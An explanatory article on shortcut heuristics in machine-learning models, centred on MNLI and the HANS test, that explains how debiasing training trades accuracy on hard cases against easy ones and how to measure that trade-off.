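# Training models out of shortcut heuristics: gains on hard cases and losses on easy ones

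## Shortcut heuristics and how models are trained out of them

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. Both premises contain every word of the hypothesis, so a model that answers "implied" whenever the words overlap gets the first pair right and the second wrong.

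That rule is a shortcut heuristic, which is a rule based on a surface cue, here the shared words, that gives the right answer for most training examples but is not a valid way to do the task. A valid method would use the core evidence, the information in the input that makes the answer correct, which in the two pairs above is who paid whom. An input with the cue is an easy case if the heuristic gives the right answer and a hard case if it gives the wrong one. A training example on which the heuristic fails is a counterexample.

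Whether an input is "easy" or "hard" depends on the heuristic, not on how difficult people find the input. For example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care" are a hard pair for the overlap rule, which would wrongly predict that the premise implies the hypothesis. The same pair is easy for a rule that predicts contradiction when only the premise contains a negation.

Debiasing training is any change to the training data or the training objective meant to stop a model from relying on a shortcut heuristic. It usually raises accuracy on the hard cases but often lowers it on the easy ones, which the model used to get right.

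### Why ordinary test scores miss shortcuts

The problem also occurs outside language tasks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects examples from across machine learning. Image classifiers that recognise cows on grass fail on cows at the beach. A network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions.

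Their toy example shows the mechanism most clearly. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules would have separated them: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned position. It did very well on new images with the same layout, but no better than chance once position no longer matched shape.

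New images laid out like the training images are in-distribution test data, so the cue predicts the answer as well as it did in training. In out-of-distribution test data, the cue no longer predicts the answer in the same way. All three rules pass an in-distribution test, so telling them apart requires an out-of-distribution test, which works only for the cue its designers had in mind. For example, varying the size of the shapes would expose a network that counts pixels but not one that relies on position.

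### MNLI and HANS

Much of the research on debiasing language models rests on one training set and one out-of-distribution test.

The training set is MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They showed crowdworkers a premise from an existing text and asked for three new sentences, called hypotheses: one definitely correct given the premise (labeled entailment), one that might be correct (neutral) and one definitely incorrect (contradiction). The three labels are roughly equally common. The premises come from ten genres, including telephone transcripts, travel guides and fiction, but the 392,702 training pairs cover only five of them. A "matched" test set covers those five and a "mismatched" one covers the rest. The mismatched set tests models on unfamiliar genres, but it is a poor test for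 shortcuts because the same workers wrote its hypotheses under much the same instructions.

On MNLI, the overlap rule is right about nine times in ten where it applies. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, searched the training set for pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and found 2,158 labelled entailment and 261 labelled otherwise. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, made their own count and got nearly the same result, with 2,139 labelled entailment, 69 neutral and 172 contradiction.

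Just over half of the 261 counterexamples that McCoy and colleagues found are weak evidence against the rule. In those 133, the premise has a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit them by adding the negation shortcut to the overlap shortcut, without working out who did what to whom. That leaves at most 128 examples, in a training set of almost 400,000, that could teach a model to use the core evidence.

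The test is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy and colleagues built around three heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise implies any hypothesis made from its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** the premise implies any unbroken run of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
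- **Constituent:** the premise implies any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. The rule fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, but the test keeps their examples separate, so no pair in the overlap part, for example, also triggers the subsequence rule. Each heuristic has five sentence templates on which it works and five on which it fails. Each of these thirty templates produced 1,000 pairs, so HANS has 30,000 pairs, half easy and half hard, all of which show the cue. McCoy and colleagues also tried to avoid other clues. They chose a vocabulary in which any noun could plausibly be the subject or object of the verbs, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was odd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the constructions a template needs.

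HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and a prediction of "neutral" or "contradiction" counts as non-entailment. A model that answers "entailment" to everything scores exactly 50% overall. Many papers report only this overall score, which is hard to interpret without separate scores for each label.

### The 2019 baseline

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order. ESIM reads the words in sequence, and SPINN builds up the sentence from a parse tree. BERT, then the state of the art, had learned from a very large body of text before its training on MNLI. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

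| Model | MNLI test | Easy: overlap | Easy: subsequence | Easy: constituent | Hard: overlap | Hard: subsequence | Hard: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

All four models were near perfect on the easy half, but nine of the twelve scores on the hard half were under 10%. Chance is 50%, so scores this low mean the models were consistently applying the wrong rule. The opening example of the judge and the actor follows one of the HANS templates. BERT got 100% of the passives right when the conclusion was implied and 0% when it wasn't.

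McCoy and colleagues attributed BERT's failure mostly to its training set, which contained too little evidence that the difference between subject and object matters for inference. They thought it unlikely that BERT could not tell the two apart, since earlier work had found the same version of BERT good at matching verbs to their subjects. If they are right, different training should help.

SPINN's results show an early sign of the tradeoff between hard and easy cases. It did better than ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model on the hard constituent cases (11% against 1% and 3%) and worse than both on the easy ones (93% against 99% and 97%). McCoy and colleagues took this to mean that SPINN relied less on the constituent rule and so lost accuracy where the rule happened to be right. The differences are weak evidence, because they are small and SPINN was also the weakest of the four models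 on MNLI.

Human results suggest that the gap between the easy and hard halves of HANS comes from the models rather than from a difference in difficulty. McCoy and colleagues gave a sample of HANS to crowdworkers and kept the 95 who passed some simple control questions. These people scored 75% on the easy half and 77% on the hard half. Crowdworkers elsewhere had scored 92% on MNLI, so HANS is clearly difficult for quick readers, but about equally so in both halves. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%.

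### Newer models

Later groups have reproduced the pattern with BERT. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, trained the model ten times with different random seeds. It averaged 84% accuracy on MNLI and 52% on HANS, and answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS pairs. Because HANS is split evenly, those figures imply accuracy of about 97% on the easy half and 7% on the hard half.

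Better pre-training improves performance on hard cases a great deal, though unevenly. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, a more strongly pre-trained relative, after ordinary training on MNLI. Scores on the hard cases were 9.5% for BERT and 80.5% for RoBERTa on overlap, 1.4% and 30.2% on subsequence, and 5.3% and 40.7% on constituent. BERT's overlap score had a standard deviation of almost ten points across three training runs, so a single run is weak evidence of whether a debiasing method has worked.

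Results were much more mixed for large language models that answered from a prompt, without separate training on MNLI. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports scores on the easy and hard cases for eight such models. GPT-4 scored above 95% on all three easy parts and 100%, 73.5% and 80% on the hard ones. LLaMA2-Chat-13B resembled BERT on the subsequence cases, scoring 99.7% on the easy ones and 6% on the hard ones. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern on word overlap, with 53.9% on the easy cases and 96.2% on the hard ones. A model that seldom answers "entailment" can score well on the hard cases without being any better at inference.

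Those models are now old, but newer ones still use MNLI's surface cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from the test sentences and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy eight language models kept. The seven that answered directly kept 36–70% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset whose writers were trying to fool strong models. The eighth, Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both (43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI), although this result comes from only 400 items per task. On new sentence pairs with premises written after 1 September 2026, all eight models kept more accuracy when the pairs imitated MNLI's style than when they avoided its known cues, so memorised test items do not seem to be the explanation.

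This experiment shows that the cues are enough to get many answers right, but not that a model ignores the nouns when it has them. Ravuru and Srivastava tested more directly whether models rely on a cue. They edited the cue out of a sentence pair without changing the correct label, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. For three contradiction cues, this edit changed BERT's predictions but had no reliable effect on RoBERTa's, though both models had trained on the same data. A cue in the dataset becomes a heuristic only if the model uses it, so someone planning debiasing training should first check whether it does.

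### The interventions, and the question they raise

Developers can train a model out of a heuristic in three broad ways. They can add counterexamples, such as sentence pairs with complete word overlap where the first sentence doesn't imply the second. They can rebalance the existing data by dropping or repeating examples until the cue no longer predicts the label. Or they can change the training objective instead of the data, for instance by giving less weight to examples the heuristic can solve.

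McCoy and colleagues tried training on counterexamples in the original HANS paper. They added 30,000 new pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its size, built from the same thirty templates as the test and split the same way between easy and hard cases. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% before. These results show no trade-off between hard and easy cases, but BERT had seen every test template in training.

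McCoy and colleagues got a different result when they left some templates out of the added data. In one run, the data included non-implied passives ("The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers") but no implied ones, such as "The judge was paid by the actor" and "The actor paid the judge", the easy case from the beginning. BERT's accuracy on the implied passives fell from 100% to 0%, and the other three models also scored 0%. McCoy and colleagues suspected that BERT had learned a new shortcut, treating every passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

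That loss looks like a fault in the training. A model can avoid the overlap rule without getting the implied passives wrong, since working out who helped whom would give the right answer for both kinds of passive.

Other losses might be a real effect of removing the heuristic. A heuristic that is right nine times in ten gives correct answers even on inputs where the model cannot yet use the core evidence, and without it the model will get some of those inputs wrong. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) offers some evidence of this. It introduced a benchmark of 124 misleading cues for models that answer questions about pictures. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples made models better at resisting cues they had not met in training, but their overall performance fell. The researchers suggested that the models may fundamentally depend on shortcuts. The result is not conclusive, because overall performance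 could also have fallen if the training had merely taught the models a new bias.

Whether a developer should accept the drop in accuracy on the easy half depends on why it happens. If the gain on hard cases can't be had without it, the developer has to weigh the two and may reasonably accept the drop. But if the drop comes from a flaw in the training, accepting it means giving up correct answers that better-chosen training could have kept.

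## Measuring what was gained and what was lost

Weighing the gain against the loss takes five numbers. Four are the model's accuracies on easy and hard cases, before and after debiasing training. The fifth is the share of easy cases among the inputs the model will receive in use. That share can differ between users, so the same training can raise overall accuracy for one user and lower it for another.

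### Building the easy and hard splits

The cleanest way to get easy and hard cases is to generate them from templates, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS, because whoever writes a template knows the right label and that the cue is there. But the scores then cover only the constructions the designer thought of, and an average over templates can hide large differences between them. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MNLI 100 times and tested every run on HANS. On average, BERT got 28% of the hard overlap cases right. That average includes 45% on conjunctions ("The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" does not entail "The presidents saw the tourists") and 1% on passives, so scores for each template are worth reporting too.

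When a simple program can detect the cue, researchers can use existing test data instead. In *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2022) selected hard cases for the overlap rule by keeping the test pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise but the label isn't entailment.

Some cues are too diffuse for a program like that. In the fact-checking dataset FEVER, a model has to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, but it can often guess the answer from the claim alone. No simple rule identifies the claims that give the answer away. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a bias-only model, a usually weak model that gets only the surface cue. They showed BERT the claims without the evidence and put the examples it got wrong into the hard set.

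A split of this kind is less exact because the bias-only model's mistakes include both true hard cases, where the cue points to the wrong answer, and inputs with no useful cue. When the model guesses, it will also get some answers right by luck (a third, if there are three equally common labels). One remedy is to split the inputs by the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct answer, and leave out those where that probability is close to chance.

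The bias-only model also has to be too weak to do the task properly, or the easy split will contain many inputs that it solved from the core evidence. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) took pairs of image classes and added a short coloured line to 30% of the training images, red for one class and blue for the other. They then tried to identify the images with the line from how confidently a network gave the right answer. Their accuracy was about 92% with a very small network and 70% with a large one, which is what they would have got by assuming that no image had the line.

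A bias-only model shouldn't score examples it trained on either, since it may have memorised them. This is a problem for benchmarks that come with only a test set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) solved it by dividing the test questions into five parts, training a text-only model on four and scoring the fifth, then rotating until every question had a score. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about video in which more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2", this training raised the score of a model that never saw the videos by 17.9 points. On MMMU, which needs a lot of background knowledge, the training added nothing, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute that mostly to knowledge from pre-training. So when a model can answer a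 question without the visual input, the dataset doesn't necessarily contain a cue that the model could learn.

They also compared their selection with a random one, which anyone building splits can do. Using hand-written filters to remove the 54% of VSI-Bench questions with the most guessable answers widened the gap between a fine-tuned model's scores with and without the video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average.

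The remaining option is to present the same content with and without the cue. Dagaev and colleagues made three versions of each set of test images: one with the coloured line that matched the class in training, one with the other class's line and one with no line. The images are otherwise identical, so differences in accuracy can't come from one version having harder images. If a model does worse with a helpful cue than with no cue, training has taught it to treat the cue as evidence against the answer it indicates.

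Whichever method supplies the cases, the test should include kinds of cases that the training data did not. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* did this by keeping whole types of cue out of fine-tuning.

### Variation between training runs

Scores on hard cases depend heavily on luck. The 100 BERT runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples, but McCoy and colleagues found this spread in accuracy (in per cent):

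| | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6 | 84.8 | 84 | under 1 |
| HANS, easy overlap | 93 | 98 | 96 | 1 |
| HANS, hard overlap | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |

Someone who trained BERT once, changed nothing and trained it again could see hard-case accuracy rise by tens of points. With a standard deviation of 12, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a gain has to exceed roughly 33 points before it stands out from chance. Five runs before and five after bring that down to about 15 points. (Both figures assume roughly normal scores and a debiased model that varies as much as the original.)

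One explanation is that the runs settle into different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. They found that the runs that did well on hard overlap cases lay in a separate basin from those that did badly (basins are regions of low training loss with higher loss between them). An average over runs may therefore mix two kinds of model, which is a good reason to publish the individual scores along with the mean.

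The problem still affects newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech-recognition model from identical starting weights with six random seeds. The error rate varied by 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training collection and by 8.57 points on recordings from a different collection. The seed with the lowest error on the training collection's held-out recordings had the highest error on the other collection, so in-distribution scores would not have helped pick a good run. The paper studies unequal error rates between groups of speakers rather than shortcuts, but the measurement problem is the same.

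A bigger test set doesn't solve the problem of variation between seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded one of their test sets from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the usual confidence interval, which reflects only the choice of test items, became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds barely changed. They also estimated that a reliable comparison would need from 1 to 94 runs, depending on the measure and the size of the difference, so it makes sense to run a few seeds first and use their spread to decide how many more to run.

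### The exchange formula and the break-even share

Take all the inputs that show the cue, and let q be the share of them that are easy. Accuracy on these inputs is q × (easy accuracy) + (1 − q) × (hard accuracy). Subtracting the value before training from the value after gives:

change in accuracy = q × (change on easy cases) + (1 − q) × (change on hard cases)

If training raises hard accuracy and lowers easy accuracy, the two effects cancel when q × (easy loss) equals (1 − q) × (hard gain). Solving for q gives the break-even share:

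break-even share = hard gain ÷ (hard gain + easy loss)

When easy cases make up more than this share, the training costs more correct answers than it adds.

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, added counterexamples to MNLI. On the overlap part of HANS, BERT's accuracy rose from 28% to 73% on hard cases and fell from 96% to 77% on easy ones. With a gain of 45 points and a loss of 19, the training raises overall accuracy as long as easy cases make up less than 45 ÷ 64, or about 70%, of the total. Half the cases in HANS are easy, so overall accuracy on this part rises by 13 points.

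MNLI has a very different mix, with 2,158 easy overlap pairs and 261 hard ones, so 89% are easy. If the HANS accuracies carried over, the trained model would get 410 fewer easy pairs right and 117 more hard pairs right, lowering its accuracy on overlap pairs by about 12 percentage points.

This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement, because BERT may do better or worse on MNLI's natural sentences than on HANS's artificial ones. For instance, it may already be right on many of the hard pairs that contain a negation. The calculation also treats all overlap pairs alike, although Min and colleagues found much smaller losses on those that fit the constituent rule. The table matches each type of MNLI pair with its own part of HANS.

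| Narrowest rule that fits the pair | Easy pairs in MNLI | Hard pairs in MNLI | Easy share | Change on easy (points) | Change on hard (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 884 | 189 | 82% | −19 | +45 | 70% |
| Subsequence | 270 | 14 | 95% | −14 | +18 | 56% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% | −2 | +5 | 71% |

The estimated loss shrinks to about 6 points, but the easy share is still above break-even in every row.

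Neither loss would show up in an ordinary test score. Overlap pairs make up only 0.6% of MNLI's training set. If the test data has a similar mix, a 12-point loss on them lowers overall accuracy by 0.07 points, while accuracy across the 100 ordinary BERT runs varied by 1.2 points. Min and colleagues measured 84% on MNLI both before and after.

A higher score on hard cases doesn't prove a net benefit either, because the net effect depends on q. The value of q should reflect the intended use, where inputs may be very different from those in HANS or MNLI. A developer can estimate it by collecting real inputs that show the cue and labelling a random sample by hand. With 200 labelled inputs and a true share near 70%, the estimate will usually be off by no more than about 6 percentage points.

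The break-even share is uncertain as well. Min and colleagues had 100 runs for the "before" scores and 15 for the "after" scores, which is enough to be confident about a gain of 45 points. If they had used a single run as the baseline, hard accuracy before training could have been anywhere from 5% to 55%, which would have put the break-even share anywhere from 78% down to 49%. The 15 "after" runs also all used the same set of added counterexamples, so they don't show how much the results depend on which counterexamples are added.

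The formula weights all mistakes equally. If a mistake on a hard case is three times as bad as one on an easy case, the gain on hard cases counts three times as much, and the break-even share in the example rises from 70% to 88%. The formula also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish a model that has become better at inference from one that merely answers "entailment" less often.

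### Test sets that share the shortcut

This assumes that the heuristic fails on the hard cases. Many researchers skip the easy and hard splits and test on a dataset from another source, expecting a model that relies on shortcuts to do badly there. This test doesn't work if the new dataset has the same shortcuts.

In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested this on models trained on the SQuAD dataset to answer questions by picking a phrase from a passage. They measured the models' reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing a phrase near the question's words. For each one, they split SQuAD's validation questions into those the shortcut can solve and those it can't, and compared accuracy on the two. They then checked whether accuracy on five other datasets ranked the models in the same order as this measure, using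 a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation for ordinary SQuAD accuracy was 0.70. It was slightly higher for three of the other datasets, but 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for Natural Questions, so these two were worse than an in-distribution test at detecting shortcut reliance.

Shared shortcuts are part of the reason. Models that Štefánik and colleagues trained on SearchQA or TriviaQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD did. But shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the best of the five at ranking the models.

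The problem extends beyond question answering. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) worked out when a change of data will reveal reliance on a shortcut. Models with better in-distribution accuracy usually do better out of distribution too, but under those conditions this pattern should disappear. The researchers found it still present in most leading benchmarks, which suggests that those benchmarks don't disturb the shortcuts enough to test for them.

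Even when a test set contains many revealing cases, its average may also not show them. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays and tested them on 71,433 images from another source. Across the models, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy had a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 images, about three quarters of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse on those images. The researchers had searched for a subset with this property, so finding one would be weak evidence by itself, but they chose the images using some models and confirmed the result on others. On random subsets, the correlation remained positive.

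Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best debiasing methods on one benchmark designed around shortcuts often do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose methods by their results on the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

Running a bias-only model on a candidate test set is an easy way to check whether the set can reveal reliance on a shortcut cue. If the model scores about as well there as on in-distribution data, the cue still works and the test will miss that reliance. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) applied a similar check to reward models, which developers use to score responses when training other models or selecting their outputs. These reward models judged responses about images, and the researchers tested how accurate the judgments could be using only the text. Text-only shortcuts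 gave high accuracy on data like the training set but much poorer results out of distribution, so those out-of-distribution sets can expose a model that ignores the images.

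## Why accuracy falls where the heuristic was right

Debiasing training can lower accuracy on easy cases for at least four reasons. Each needs a different remedy, and test results can often show which one applies.

| Cause | What happens | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lost information | On some inputs the cue was the best available guide, and the model no longer uses it | The losses fall on easy cases with unclear core evidence. Accuracy with a helpful cue drops to the level without a cue, but no lower |
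| Overcorrection | The model now treats the cue as evidence against the answer it used to favour | Accuracy with a helpful cue drops below the level without a cue, even where the core evidence is clear |
| Lost training signal | Easy examples count for less in training, so the model learns less from them | Accuracy also falls on inputs without the cue, and ordinary training on a smaller dataset does similar damage |
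| Side effects | The training changes how the model uses other features | Accuracy changes on the easy and hard cases of some other cue |

Accuracy can fall for several reasons at once. Distinguishing lost information from overcorrection requires testing the model on the same content with and without the cue, such as the images with and without a coloured line that Dagaev and colleagues used.

### Lost information

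A numerical example shows how large this loss can be. Suppose a task has two equally common answers. The cue points to the right answer 90% of the time and the core evidence does so 80% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the cue is right 69% of the time, so always following the cue is the most accurate rule. This rule gets every easy case right and every hard case wrong, for an overall accuracy of 90%. A model that ignores the cue gets 80% on both easy and hard cases.

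If the core evidence is right 95% of the time, it is right in 68% of the cases where it disagrees with the cue, so ignoring the cue doesn't reduce accuracy. The cue still affects how confident a model should be, which is 99% when the two agree and only 68% when they don't. Most training minimises a loss based on the model's probabilities, not its error count, so using the cue would still lower the loss.

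Real datasets mix clear and unclear inputs. Suppose the core evidence is 99% reliable on half of the inputs and 70% reliable on the other half. The most accurate rule then uses the core evidence on the clear half and the cue on the unclear half.

| Reliability of core evidence | Rule | Easy cases (%) | Hard cases (%) | Overall, with 90% easy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Most accurate | 100 | 0 | 90 |
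| 80% | Ignore the cue | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 95% | Most accurate | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 95% | Ignore the cue | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Half 99%, half 70% | Most accurate | 99.5 | 49.5 | 94.5 |
| Half 99%, half 70% | Ignore the cue | 84.5 | 84.5 | 84.5 |

In the mixed case, ignoring the cue lowers accuracy on easy cases by 15 points. The whole loss comes from the unclear easy cases, where accuracy drops from 100% to 70%. Accuracy on the clear ones stays at 99%.

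The break-even share here is 35 ÷ (35 + 15), or 70%. This equals the reliability of the core evidence on the unclear inputs, because following the cue on those inputs helps only if the cue is right more often than the evidence.

This loss is built into ColorMNIST, a well-known benchmark in which models predict whether a handwritten digit is below five. Its creators flipped a quarter of the labels at random. As *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) explains, the digit's shape therefore gives the right label only 75% of the time, while its colour is more informative but unstable. A model that learns to ignore colour has to lose accuracy on data like the training set. That loss is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model would lose on tasks where the core features clearly indicate the label.

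Removing a shortcut feature can also discard useful information in real text. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, trained a classifier to detect toxic comments, then replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay", with a placeholder. Overall accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%, but among comments that contained "gay", it fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. Khani and Liang noted that some comments are toxic when they refer to one group but not another. The identity term is core evidence in those comments, so removing it was bound to cause errors. Some of the measured loss may not be real, because a few labels looked biased, such as the toxic label annotators gave to "username is gay".

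The average loss in accuracy can be small. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) used 11 natural distribution shifts to compare standard models with models trained to be more robust. The robust models were 1.9 points less accurate in distribution (86.8% against 88.7%) and 7.1 points more accurate out of distribution (72.3% against 65.2%). Combining the two models' predictions gave 90.3% in distribution, better than either alone. This suggests that each model used information the other lacked, although combining any two models often helps somewhat.

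### Overcorrection, lost signal and side effects

A simple calculation shows how overcorrection can arise. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a task in which the cue and the core evidence are both noisy numbers, and asks which linear classifier is best for each group of inputs. On easy cases, the best one counts the cue in favour of the answer it usually goes with. On hard cases, the best one counts it against that answer. If both numbers have a mean one standard deviation from zero, the accuracies are:

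| Classifier | Easy cases (%) | Hard cases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best for easy cases | 92 | 50 |
| Ignores the cue | 84 | 84 |
| Best for hard cases | 50 | 92 |

Training on hard cases alone would push a model towards the last row, which is roughly what happened to BERT when McCoy and colleagues left the implied passives out of their added data. In the middle row, accuracy falls by 8 points because the model ignores the information in the cue. This loss nearly disappears when the core evidence is clear. If the mean of that evidence is three standard deviations from zero, ignoring the cue lowers accuracy by about 0.05 points.

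The fine-tuning experiment in *Escaping the SpuriVerse* also shows signs of overcorrection. Every image in the main training set was generated and had a misleading cue that pointed to a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two vision-language models on new images with misleading cues and on ordinary images.

| Fine-tuning data | Misleading: Qwen | Misleading: Llama | Ordinary: Qwen | Ordinary: Llama |
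|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 41.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 |
| Misleading only | 78.4 | 80.0 | 67.2 | 56.8 |
| Misleading and ordinary | 64.8 | 71.2 | 74.5 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary only | 34.4 | 48.8 | 79.8 | 71.2 |

Adding ordinary images to the training set recovered about half of the loss. Overcorrection would explain this, because a model trained only on misleading cues is rewarded for avoiding whatever answer the cue suggests. But the misleading images were synthetic and the ordinary ones were not, so some of the loss may have come from the models adapting to generated images.

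Lost training signal is easier to estimate in advance. Many debiasing methods give easy examples less weight, but a model learns vocabulary and grammar, as well as the shortcut, from those examples. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training examples are easy and each counts a tenth as much as a hard one. A standard formula for the effective number of examples divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. The result is 190² ÷ 109, or about 331, so the model has in effect lost two thirds of its data. The formula is only a rough guide for neural networks. A direct check is to train normally on a random third of the data and see whether accuracy falls about as much as it does with the reweighted examples.

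Side effects occur because cues are often correlated, so a model that can no longer use one may rely more on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to maximize a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

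Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from overcorrection or a shift to another bias. The difference appears only in the responses a model produces after training on the corrected reward. They therefore recommend generating such responses and measuring several biases in them, not just the one the developer set out to remove.

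*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) similarly found that reducing one social bias in language models often made others worse, and sometimes made the text less coherent. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) found that, after controlling for in-distribution accuracy, higher scores on some out-of-distribution tests went with lower scores on others. The pairs of tests that showed this pattern differed between language models. A better result on HANS is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped using shortcuts in general.

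### The argument that the loss is unavoidable

Lost information is the basis of an argument that any cure for a shortcut must cost accuracy on easy cases. It has three premises:

1. In data like the training set, the cue predicts the answer.
2. On some inputs, the cue is a better guide than the core evidence.
3. Ordinary training already comes close to the best use of both.

If all three hold, a model that stops using the cue must become less accurate on data like the training set. If its accuracy on hard cases rises, its accuracy on easy cases must therefore fall.

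The first premise is true of any shortcut heuristic. The usual objection is to the second, because a model that had learned the task would not need the cue when the full input determines the answer. HANS is an example, since the linguists' high scores show that its sentences contain nearly everything needed for the right answer. By that standard, most of BERT's drop in accuracy on easy overlap cases in the experiment by Min and colleagues was avoidable.

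The third premise can fail too. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, built a dataset in which every input is a list of 300 numbers. One number always gives the right answer. Another, the cue, agrees with it 90% of the time but is ten times as large. The other 298 are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but on new data it got only about 90% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones right. A model that used only the always-correct number would have scored 100% on both, so better training could have raised both accuracies at once.

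Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to ordinary training's bias toward small weights. Because the cue is ten times as large as the core evidence, it has the same effect with a tenth of the weight. The model uses the cue to fit the easy examples and memorises the noise in the hard ones. They prove that this can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than training examples.

Newer work supports the idea that the training procedure is often at fault. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the answer depends on whether two input values match, so neither is useful alone. A third value usually agrees with the answer. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, favours this third value, although the other two always determine the answer. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve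 Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) also studies tasks in which the core evidence always determines the answer, and finds that larger training steps reduced reliance on the shortcut.

Some debiasing training lowers accuracy only slightly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) trained reward models against preferences for length, jargon and vagueness together, and their average score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by about 0.9%. But the models still preferred longer responses more than people did, so part of the shortcut remained, and removing the rest might have lowered the score further.

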